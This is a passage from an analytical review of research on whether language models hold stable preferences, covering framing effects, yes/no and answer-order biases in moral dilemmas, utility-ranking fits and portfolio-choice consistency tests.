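The bigger problem is that the best choice depends on what other people choose. Nobody dies if everyone picks A or if most people pick B. Someone who cares about other people's lives as well as their own has a good reason to choose B if they expect most people to do the same. If they expect almost everyone to choose A, a vote for B would probably just add one more death. The wording is a clue to how others will vote, as long as they are reading the same text, and in this experiment the clue was accurate. If the models' answers had been the real vote, everyone would have survived under the majority wording, and the few who chose B under the personal wording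 would have died.

So a chooser with one fixed ranking could switch between the wordings without contradicting itself. In the disease problem, by contrast, the number of people a program saves doesn't depend on how others read the question. Wang and Zhang could have separated the two explanations by telling the models how many others had chosen B. If the answers still differed between the wordings, the wording itself would be the cause.

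One of their own results counts against this more generous explanation. The share choosing B rose from 5% under the personal wording to 81% under the majority wording in trials without visible reasoning, but only from 0.3% to 25% in trials with it. If models switched because they had thought about the other voters, we would expect a larger rise when they reasoned. But reasoning may also have led them to notice that A is always safe. The comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of trials may differ in other ways.

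The shift also varied widely between families. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%, a change small enough to be chance. Each family had only three models in the test. Because the researchers set the temperature at 0.1, the 20 answers from each model were probably close to repeats, so these family results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers would be.

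### Which stage of training produces the biases?

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. It then usually goes through instruction tuning, where it is trained on example requests and answers so that it does what users ask. Earlier work had found stronger biases in many models after instruction tuning, so the example answers seemed a possible source. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the examples between models, which they call cross-tuning.

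They started with two models whose training data are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Instruction tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. One was the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, tuning lowered OLMo's score from 0.00 to −0.13 and raised T5's from 0.09 to 0.17.

Before making the swap, Itzhak and colleagues tested how much a model's bias depends on chance in training, such as the order of the examples. They tuned each model three times on its usual examples with different random settings. Individual bias scores varied between runs, slightly more than scores on a knowledge test did. The three-run averages correlated with the original tuned models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so they preserved the original pattern only in part.

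Then they tuned OLMo on T5's examples and T5 on OLMo's, again three times each. This gave twelve models, one for every combination of pretrained model, set of examples and random setting. They scored each model on 32 biases, including the 30 from Malberg and colleagues, and used its scores as its profile. If the examples caused the biases, models tuned on the same examples should have similar profiles. If pretraining caused them, models tuned from the same pretrained model should have similar profiles regardless of the examples.

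The profiles grouped better by pretrained model than by the examples used to tune them. A standard measure of how well groups hold together, with a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by examples and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that sorted the models without being given their origins separated OLMo from T5 almost perfectly. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on two shared sets of examples.

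The measure of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a lot. To save money, the researchers also used a cheaper form of tuning and cut T5's examples from 15 million to 350,000, which could have weakened their influence. The replication eases this concern because the Llama2 and Mistral versions had been fully tuned.

Even if pretraining is the main source of these biases, it doesn't follow that models learn human shortcuts from human writing. OLMo and T5 both learned from large amounts of human text, yet their certainty effects went in opposite directions. They also differ in size and design, and all of these differences fall under "pretraining" in the experiment. The result is also consistent with the no-preference reading, because the Echo would get its word associations from pretraining too. The experiment does make it less likely that a model's biases are mostly copied from the example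 answers used in instruction tuning.

### What people value, or how people write?

The heuristics reading requires that models learn both values and shortcuts from text. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. The opposing view, which the authors associate with the phrase "stochastic parrots", is that models only reproduce patterns in text. On that view, a model choosing between two lives would pick the one that sounds more like a happy story, without weighing how much money a longer life is worth.

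The researchers wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told to answer as an adult American and chose between the same pairs, each in a separate query.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. This doesn't mean that the model knows people better than they know each other, because people want different things and are inconsistent. When they saw a pair again four weeks later, they chose the same story only 74% of the time. After adjusting for these differences and this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people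 truly preferred in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first.

A model could agree with people on whole stories just by picking the happier-sounding one, so trade-offs between details are a harder test. The researchers estimated how strongly each detail influenced choices, then divided the effect of longevity by the effect of income to see how much income a longer life was worth. Randomness in the answers weakens both effects by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio. When answering directly, GPT-5.4 reacted 1.84 times as strongly as people to longevity and 1.27 times as strongly to income, so it valued longevity about 1.84/1.27 = 1.45 times as highly as people did, relative to money. It put about a third less weight on hardship at work than people did.

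Abdel Haq and colleagues count this as a success because chance could explain both gaps. But the estimates are so imprecise that GPT-5.4 could value longevity almost twice as highly as people do. Still, the model seems to have learned roughly how people trade money against other goods, which would be hard for a model that only recognised happy stories. The smaller models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini matched people less well.

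GPT-5.4's trade-offs were also less stable than its choices. For the same stories, it gave longevity about 1.6 times as much weight relative to income when it reasoned before answering as when it answered directly, and hardship about 2.6 times as much. When it answered directly, its bias towards stories in a particular position was also opposite to people's and about five times as strong. If GPT-5.4 has a single ranking of lives, it is hard to say which set of trade-offs reflects it.

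The instruction to answer as an adult American limits what the study can show about the model's own preferences. A good insurance analyst can predict which policies customers will buy without wanting any of them. Abdel Haq and colleagues don't claim that the model understands human preferences, and they concede that it may have learned biases that look like preferences. Their results make it more plausible that a model could learn a fairly detailed set of values from text, but they don't show whether those values guide the model when nobody asks it to imitate a person.

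### Problems that models have seen before

The disease problem appears in so many textbooks and articles that almost any model has been trained on text about it. This makes comparisons with people difficult, because Tversky and Kahneman's students were seeing it for the first time.

Suri and colleagues had planned to use the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake, and Suri described it in a widely read social media post. The next day, ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that further training with human feedback had caused the change, so they wrote a new problem with the same structure.

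Three years later, Imperatrice and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Jev. It answered a well-known version correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer. They then wrote 30 more versions. Jev was always right on eleven, always wrong on nine, and wrong in 54% of responses overall. They don't claim this proves memorisation. Still, a researcher who used only the well-known version would have concluded that Jev doesn't make the mistake.

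Memorisation could also produce a framing effect, because textbooks report how people answer the disease problem. A model could repeat that result without having any general shortcut about losses. Jev's probabilities moved in the published direction on the original framing problem and in the opposite direction on the edited one, which fits this explanation. It could also be a coincidence, since each version was a single problem.

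The other studies vary in how well they guard against memorisation. Wang and Zhang used one puzzle and didn't create a new version of it. Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in new details for every test, but the structure of the tests still followed published experiments, and GPT-4o was also one of the models they tested. Abdel Haq and colleagues had the strictest control, because they questioned GPT-5.4 before publishing their human results. However, they never described the same life in two ways, so their study can't show whether rewording would change GPT-5.4's preferences between lives.

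## What does it show when answer order or a yes/no form changes the choice?

When a model changes its answer because a question ends in "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", the change is hard to explain as a learned human habit or as the model treating the wording as a hint. Either explanation may hold when a model reacts to the word "die". Much of the evidence that changes like reversing "yes or no" affect answers comes from moral dilemmas.

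### Four studies of moral dilemmas

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses two questions about the same situation to illustrate how chatbots behave. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. The first question is whether you leave the call to help, and the second is whether you stay on the call rather than help. If you answer "no" to both, you contradict yourself.

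*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of this behaviour. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first study compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. People and models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction.

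In the second study, 474 new participants and the models saw versions of the dilemmas in which the same act was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. The omission bias appeared again. Most models also leaned towards "no", so their advice changed with the phrasing of the question, while people did not show this bias. GPT-4o was an exception in an earlier preprint of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. For the third study, Cheung and colleagues recruited 491 people and adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases.

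Omission bias is weak evidence that models lack preferences. Someone who refuses to intervene in either direction may care more about what they do than about what happens. The lean towards "no" is stronger evidence, because the two answers about the roommate commit the speaker to incompatible acts.

Omission bias is easy to confuse with a bias toward the word "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 pairs of questions, including one about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for you to tell him to kill the deer to end its suffering, and the question is whether you do. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether you stop him. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias because the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. But a model biased toward the word "no" would also answer "no" to both,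 so their measure can't distinguish the two biases.

The share of "no, no" pairs ranged from 6% for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model gave fewer of them. Most of the models still responded to the outcomes, since five of the eight favoured the same outcome in both versions in 64% to 84% of pairs. A model that ignored the outcomes and said "no" with the same probability q in both versions would do so with probability 2q(1 − q), which can't exceed 50%. Some of this consistency could still come from a word such as "stop" making a model more likely to say "yes".

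### Does chat training cause the lean towards "no"?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only pretraining, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier attributes these biases to companies training chatbots towards behaviour that they and their users consider good. Centaur also had further training but did not develop strong biases, which suggests that the kind of training matters.

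*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also supports this conclusion. It tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, and found human-like biases, particularly after further training.

This can be true even though the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues found that models' bias profiles grouped mainly by how the models were pretrained. The experiment compared tuned models with one another. If all chat training added a similar lean towards "no", every model in the comparison would have it, so it wouldn't help to sort them into groups. Pretraining could then explain most of the differences between the models even if tuning gave them a shared bias. The fourth study can't settle the matter because it used only one family of models,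 and because a model without chat training may answer dilemmas too erratically to show a steady lean.

### What is a model drawn to when it says "no"?

When a question ends "answer yes or no", "no" is a negative verdict, a particular word and the last option. A model could favour it for any of these reasons. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated these possibilities with a method he calls crossed symmetrisation. He listed every feature of the question that shouldn't affect the answer, gave each feature two versions, and asked the question in every combination to measure each feature's effect.

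Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Each asks whether to sacrifice something for a greater good, such as one person's life to save others. He asked some questions with "approve" and some with "oppose", so a model that supports the act should say "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second. The score is the share of answers that support the act when the verb is "approve", minus the share when it is "oppose". A model that responds only to the act scores zero, while one that leans towards "no" scores below zero, because "no" counts against the act when the verb is "approve" and for it when the verb is "oppose".

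He then measured this gap with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first. A bias toward the word "no" makes the gap negative in both orders, while a bias toward whichever answer comes last makes the gap change sign. So the average of the two gaps measures the effect of the word, and half the difference measures the effect of the order. These two effects add up to the gap in the usual "yes or no" format.

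| Model | Gap with "yes" first | Gap with "no" first | Part due to order | Part due to the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −32 points | +4 | −18 | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | −21 | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −86 | −20 | −33 | −53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, extended reasoning | −39 | −15 | −12 | −27 |

The gaps with "no" first come from subtracting one of the two parts from the other. Printing "no" before "yes" removes nearly all of Sonnet's apparent bias on the same dilemmas. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had gaps of less than 4 points in the usual format. All of these models have had chat training, so chat training doesn't always produce a strong lean towards "no".

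Comparing "approve" with "oppose" can't show whether a model favors the word "no" or favors rejecting things. Huang therefore replaced the words with the labels A and B, and varied which letter stood for which verdict. A model that leaned toward rejection would choose whichever letter meant rejection. He found almost no such tendency. Six of seven confidence intervals included zero, and the seventh excluded it with an estimate of only −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Haiku's interval was too wide to rule out a moderate lean.

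Answer position still mattered. Haiku picked the last option about 70% of the time with "yes" and "no", and about 79% with A and B. Two small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) did favour one verdict, but that verdict was "yes".

Huang's result weakens the idea that current chatbots have a general tendency to reject, but it doesn't show what the older models in the 2025 study were responding to, because he tested newer ones. He did test Sonnet on Cheung and colleagues' exact question wording. The gap was only −12 points in the usual format and +1 once he balanced the order, with a confidence interval from −12 to +16. This is consistent with a pure order effect, but also with a word effect nearly as large as the one in the table. His method also doesn't address the omission bias, because a reluctance to act could be part of a model's moral view.

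### Did a moral view remain?

To judge whether the yes/no answers were distorted, Huang needed a measure of each model's view that didn't use them. He had models rate how acceptable an act or its alternative was, using 24 versions of the question that combined two scales (0–10 and 0–100), two scale directions, three wordings, and the choice of which option to rate. For each dilemma, he subtracted the alternative's average rating from the act's. The result, θ, runs from −1 (firmly against the act) to +1 (firmly for it).

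For the larger commercial models, θ typically varied by 0.12 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, although each rating came from a separate conversation. When the models instead chose between the two courses of action without labels or a scale, their choices correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.90 in most cases, with the exception of Gemini-3-Flash at 0.31.

The ratings show that the yes/no answers misrepresent something fairly stable in the model, but only rewording the stories, which Huang names as a next step, could show that it is a preference as defined here. Huang argues that there would be no reason for answers from separate conversations to agree unless the model had an internal disposition that doesn't depend on format. This goes too far for preferences, because the Echo's answers could also agree, though it has no ranking. Huang kept the text of each dilemma the same, and if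 the words of a story about assisted dying always lead the Echo towards disapproval, it will disapprove on every scale.

A model can also be consistent because it has no view at all. Nemotron-3-Nano, one of the small models, gave ratings that varied by only 0.20 between versions, as little as some commercial models, but it rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle of the scale.

The format mattered most where a model was undecided. Huang describes this with a formula:

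P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the model supports the act, and σ converts a score gap between two options into a probability. The size of the push from the format is m, and the push is positive or negative depending on which way round the question is. s determines how sharply the model's answers change as its view moves away from neutral. For the effect of answer order on Sonnet, m is 0.13. With s at 0.16, within the range he estimated for the Claude models, if Sonnet is neutral on a dilemma (θ = 0), it supports the act 69% of the time in one format and 31% in the other. If it is fairly firmly in favour (θ = 0.6), the figures are 99% and 95%.

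Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They had a language model answer scenarios as a follower of each of five moral philosophies, and kept the 218 on which the philosophies disagreed. The eight models gave "no, no" answers to 30% of these on average, but to only 12% of a sample of the scenarios the researchers left out.

### Are people really free of these effects?

In Cheung and colleagues' second study, the wording moved people's choices by about 12 percentage points on average, and not consistently towards "no". Huang interprets this as robustness, but each participant judged each dilemma only once. If rewording moves some people from "yes" to "no" and others the other way, these shifts cancel out in the average, so more than 12% of people may have given an answer that depended on the wording.

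People also show order effects. In written surveys they tend to favour options near the top of a list, the opposite of what Huang found for Claude models with "yes" and "no". The models differ from people in the size, direction and predictability of the shift. When Huang repeated one version of a question, most models gave the same answer nearly every time. Yet for 15% to 50% of dilemmas, depending on the model, at least two equivalent versions produced opposite majority answers, which repeating a single version would not have revealed.

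Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments can't be upheld. This leaves open whether a better measurement would have found a preference.

### Choosing between money now and money later

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes experiments in which 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The 960 prompts combined ten time horizons, eight scenarios, three sizes of the larger sum, two answer orders and two label styles. The researchers treated a choice that flipped when the order changed as expressing no preference.

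Their main test has a right answer. If the money must arrive within one to five years, only the six-month option meets the deadline. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. The researchers traced this to the position of the options rather than indecision. A model that always picks the option in one position will be wrong about half the time when the options are listed in both orders. Raising the ten-year payment from $100,000 to $500,000 or changing the labels made almost no difference.

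Without a deadline, the same model kept its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options. So a model can let position decide one kind of question and still have a steady preference on a closely related one. Failing the deadline question also doesn't show that the model is indifferent to getting the money in time, since it may not have worked out that ten years is too late. On that question, only some commercial models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the option that could deliver in time in 95% to 100% of trials.

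### From a flipped answer to a missing preference

A model may still have a preference between two outcomes if swapping the answers changes its choice. The argument for the no-preference reading is that a preference is for an outcome, and swapping the answers leaves the outcomes unchanged, so a model whose choice changes was not choosing between the outcomes and had no preference between them. The inference from a changed choice is weak, because a choice can depend on both an outcome and its position.

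Suppose the Ranker, which scores the certain program 1 point above the gamble, also gives 2 extra points to whichever answer comes first. When the certain program comes first, it leads by 3 points and the Ranker picks it 95% of the time. When it comes second, it trails by 1 point and the Ranker picks it 27% of the time. The more common answer flips although the ranking of the programs never changes. If the Echo has the same pull towards the first answer but favors neither program, it picks the certain program 88% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. A researcher who sees only which answer is more common gets the same flip from both.

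When answer order or a yes/no form changes a model's choice, the format had a stronger effect on that question than any preference did. The model may have real preferences that a strong format effect hides on most questions. It may have no preference, so the format decides the answer. Or the format effect may be small and change the choice only when the model values the options about equally.

| Test | Format hides a preference | Format replaces a preference | Format matters only near a tie |
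|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores in both orders | A lean towards one outcome is left over | Nothing is left over | A clear lean on most questions |
| Make one option steadily better | Flips stop once the difference is large | Flips continue | Flips stop almost at once |
| Ask for ratings or a free choice | Same ranking as the leftover lean | No steady ranking | Same ranking as the ordinary choices |

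The first test needs the model's scores or many repeated answers, because a single answer in each order shows only whether the choice flipped. Researchers often average over both orders to cancel the effect of position, which assumes that the effect is equally strong in both. Huang's results cast doubt on a constant effect, since it changed with the labels and, in individual dilemmas, differed from the average by up to 0.5 in either direction. Researchers can also measure the effect by giving a model two identical options.

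The Echo may pass the second test by imitation, as it may with the plainly better program in the disease problem. The third test guards against preferences that appear in only one answer format, as many human preferences did in the betting experiments.

On these tests, the Claude models in Huang's study seem to have leanings that a question's format partly hides. Their ratings and free choices largely agree, and their choices flip mostly on dilemmas where they are nearly neutral, much as in Buchanan and Foster's investment experiment.

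Qwen3-4B's deadline answers are the better candidate for a missing preference, because making the later sum five times larger barely changed them. But a very strong bias towards one answer position would also make the sum look irrelevant if the researchers recorded only the choices. With the scores for each answer, they could check whether a larger sum narrowed the gap between them without changing the choice.

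## Do a model's choices fit one stable ranking?

Huang measured models' views on 20 moral dilemmas that all had the same form. A model with one stable ranking would be consistent across a much wider range of choices. Its choice between a kayak and a horse would fit the same ranking as its choice between a carbon tax and a government shutdown. Researchers can test this by fitting a single ranking to thousands of forced choices and checking whether it predicts choices they left out of the fit.

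### Fitting a ranking to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted rankings to the choices of 23 language models. Each prompt forced the model to choose between two events from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, then repeated it with the events in the opposite order, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

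They gave every event a mean value μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the model draws a new value for each event from a bell curve whenever it chooses. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. This is a random utility model, like the one hidden in softmax, with a slightly different shape of noise. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

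Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a cloud storage account 84% of the time, and the storage account over $10 also 84% of the time. If the variances in each pair add up to 1, the fit puts the kayak one unit above the storage account and the storage account one unit above the $10, because Φ(1) is 0.84. It then predicts, without any data on that pair, that the model will choose the kayak over the $10 in Φ(2) = 98% of trials. If the model usually takes the $10 instead, no ranking can explain all three results.

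The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so after each round of fitting the researchers queried additional pairs whose events had close fitted values and had appeared in few comparisons. They tested the ranking on held-out pairs by counting how often the model's more common choice was the event with the higher fitted value, which would happen half the time by chance.

### Do larger models have more coherent rankings?

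Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted rankings predicted held-out choices better in larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples.

The values fitted to larger models' choices also came closer to those of an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The trend held even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the value of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the values of particular candidates winning it.

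The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results rule out a large model that answers each question at random. But each event was worded the same way in every comparison, so, like Huang's ratings, the results don't rule out the Echo. Even a held-out pair contained two sentences the model had already judged in other pairs, so steady associations with each sentence would be enough to give the Echo an orderly ranking.

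The choice of events also makes coherence easier to achieve. Cycles mostly arise between options of similar value, and in a list that ranges from a kayak to an asteroid impact, many triples contain only easy comparisons.

Evidence from inside the models has a similar limitation. The researchers trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict an event's value from the model's internal activity while it processed only that event's description. The probes worked better in larger models, so something like a value is available before any comparison. But the Echo's word associations would also show up in its internal activity.

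To test whether the values depended on the prompt, Mazeika and colleagues varied it in five ways for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated everything into six other languages, added typos and odd punctuation, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, and put the question after long software-engineering logs. The fitted values correlated strongly across the variations, whereas randomly generated values did not.

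The translations are the best part of this evidence because they changed the words describing every event. The researchers' "framing" test changed only the question, such as by asking which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer". It didn't describe the same event first as lives saved and then as lives lost. Also, even with a strong correlation across 500 very different events, events ranked close together can swap places, and the two programs in the disease problem would be ranked close together.

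### Does averaging create the stability?

The researchers combined both orders before fitting the ranking, so if a model always picked option A, whichever event was listed first, they recorded a 50–50 split between the two events. A critic could object that they removed this instability and then reported that the remaining preferences were stable.

Their defence is that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by picking the same letter every time. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. Regardless of order, it took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Position decided the answer only when the money and the car were close in value.

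The researchers also report that averaging greatly improved the ranking's predictions, and they call this strong evidence that the habit of choosing the letter A signals indifference. The evidence is weaker than they claim, because a ranking of events can't account for that habit, so removing its effect would improve the fit whatever its cause.

Averaging choices can hide a real preference. Suppose the Ranker scores the car 0.5 points above the money but gives 5 extra points to whichever option comes first. It picks the car 99.6% of the time when the car comes first and 1.1% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.3%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the score gaps, which are 5.5 and −4.5, recovers the 0.5-point preference for the car.

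Averaging over orders can't create a ranking where none exists, though. An Echo that responded only to position would average 50–50 on every pair, and no ranking would predict its choices better than chance. The objection does limit the result, because an averaged ranking describes what a model tends to choose over many prompts, while a user who asks once may get an answer that depends on the order of the options. The same applies to averages over wordings.

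### Why next-word probabilities form a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster measured more directly how strongly a model favours an option, by reading the scores of the answer tokens in seven open-weight models. For five commercial models, whose scores are only partly available, they relied mostly on repeated answers.

Their proof that softmax is a random utility model starts by giving every token i a total value of u_i + τε_i, where u_i is its logit, τ is the temperature and ε_i is random noise. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Token i has the highest total if, for every rival j, the rival's noise is below (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε_i. For any given ε_i, the probability of this is the product of the probabilities for each rival. The exponents in the product add up to a single sum, and averaging over all possible values of ε_i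 gives

P(i) = 1 / Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)

which is the softmax formula with its top and bottom divided by exp(u_i/τ). With two tokens, a gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, it gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is the Ranker's 73%.

If a model gives each option in a prompt a number, those numbers always rank the options consistently. A test for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, therefore has to use separate prompts.

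### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster offered models pairs of portfolios from a set of 170. Expected returns ran from 2% to 18%, and standard deviations, which measure how much the return could vary, ran from 10% to 55%. The models answered with a single letter. Six tests each gave a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the researchers checked | Lowest model | Highest model |
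|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether all the probability goes to the listed answers | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Whether three separate comparisons fit one order | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Whether a portfolio that improves gradually passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
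| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Every model favoured the plainly better portfolio every time. Transitivity was also high. The researchers counted only triples in which two comparisons implied an answer to the third, so random choices would score 0.5. Their discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but their results list 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, meaning it broke about one implied order in seven. Some of the comparisons behind these scores had a plainly better option, which makes the test easier.

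For reflexivity, a model that gives two identical portfolios probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 after rounding, so they put almost all the probability on one position. An investor loses no money from this, because the portfolios are the same. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows position bias with different portfolios too, although they write that it appears only with identical ones. They counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons with a plainly better option. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in 42% of those where the model valued the two about equally.

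All the tests except completeness and reflexivity used scores averaged over both orders, so the objection to averaging also applies here. The count of position-driven choices partly addresses this objection by showing where averaging affected the results.

The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives. A score of 0.5 means that adding the worse portfolio multiplied or divided the odds between the other two by three. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 to about 1.2.

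### Why the order can hold while the strength changes

The sign of the score gap determines which option a model favours, and the size of the gap determines how strongly. A disturbance can change the size a great deal without changing the sign.

In the open-weight models, the average gap was 6.1 points when one portfolio was plainly better, 4.2 points when the choice involved a trade-off, and 1.8 points when the model valued the portfolios about equally. Changing the odds by a factor of 15 shifts the gap by about 2.7 points. If an irrelevant third portfolio reduces a gap of 6.1 to 3.4, the model still picks the better portfolio 97% of the time. If the same shift reduces a gap of 1.8 to −0.9, the model picks the portfolio it originally favored 29% of the time, down from 86%.

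One of the training experiments in Buchanan and Foster shows that a model can fail these tests and still have an order. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a formula for valuing portfolios. The scores of one early version matched the formula almost perfectly, but it got only 0.606 on equal treatment of identical portfolios and 0.355 on independence. We know this model had a stable order for pairs of portfolios because the researchers had trained it to have one. When they changed the training to penalise these failures directly, the two test scores rose to 0.994 and 0.948.

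Unstable preference strength matters for conclusions about how much a model prefers something. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from their fitted values and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They assumed that the value of N lives is a·ln(N) + b, with separate a and b for each country. If a is the same for both countries, a ten-to-one rate requires a difference in value of only 2.3a. When a is 0.3, that is about 0.7 units. In some models, a change of prompt can easily shift values that much, which would turn equal treatment into a ten-to-one rate. The order of the countries may be right, but the size of the rate is much less certain.

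### How stable is a model's attitude to risk?

To estimate how much each model dislikes risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that it values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation (both in percent) and β the aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011.

The difference is enough to change decisions, such as the choice between a portfolio with an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation and one with a 14% return and a 30% standard deviation. Under the formula, a model is more likely to take the riskier portfolio if its β is below about 0.0074. Qwen3-8B, with an estimated β of 0.0031, would take it 75% of the time. Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would take the safer one 58% of the time.

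The researchers then repeated the experiment with two other versions of the prompt, one with the same figures in a compact layout and one with mild synonyms such as "select" for "choose".

| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact layout | β, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
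| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4's attitude to risk hardly changed. Ministral's risk aversion fell by more than half, so under either new prompt it would switch to the riskier portfolio in the example. Llama went from fairly cautious to almost indifferent to risk when only the layout changed. All three models kept choosing the plainly better portfolio under every prompt. So Llama and Ministral consistently prefer more return and less risk, but how much extra return they require for taking more risk depends on the prompt.

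Buchanan and Foster compared immediate answers with answers after written reasoning in four of the smaller models, and reasoning increased the position bias in all four. For Llama, being listed first had the same effect as adding about 4.5 percentage points of return, before the formula's penalty for risk, and reasoning raised this to 14 points. Qwen3-8B went from a mild bias towards the first option to a stronger one towards the second.

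### Improving an option step by step

A ranking that fits a model's choices among a fixed list of events may not predict its choices between new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with events from the *Utility Engineering* list. A model that prefers a job with decent pay to some alternative would contradict itself if it chose that alternative over the same job with better pay.

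The researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT), chose events that they could make better or worse by changing one property. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each event, making a "ladder" of seven steps. The researchers revised the ladders and kept only those for which GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put the shuffled steps in exactly the right order. A further check removed ladders with several doubtful steps, leaving 100 of the original 146.

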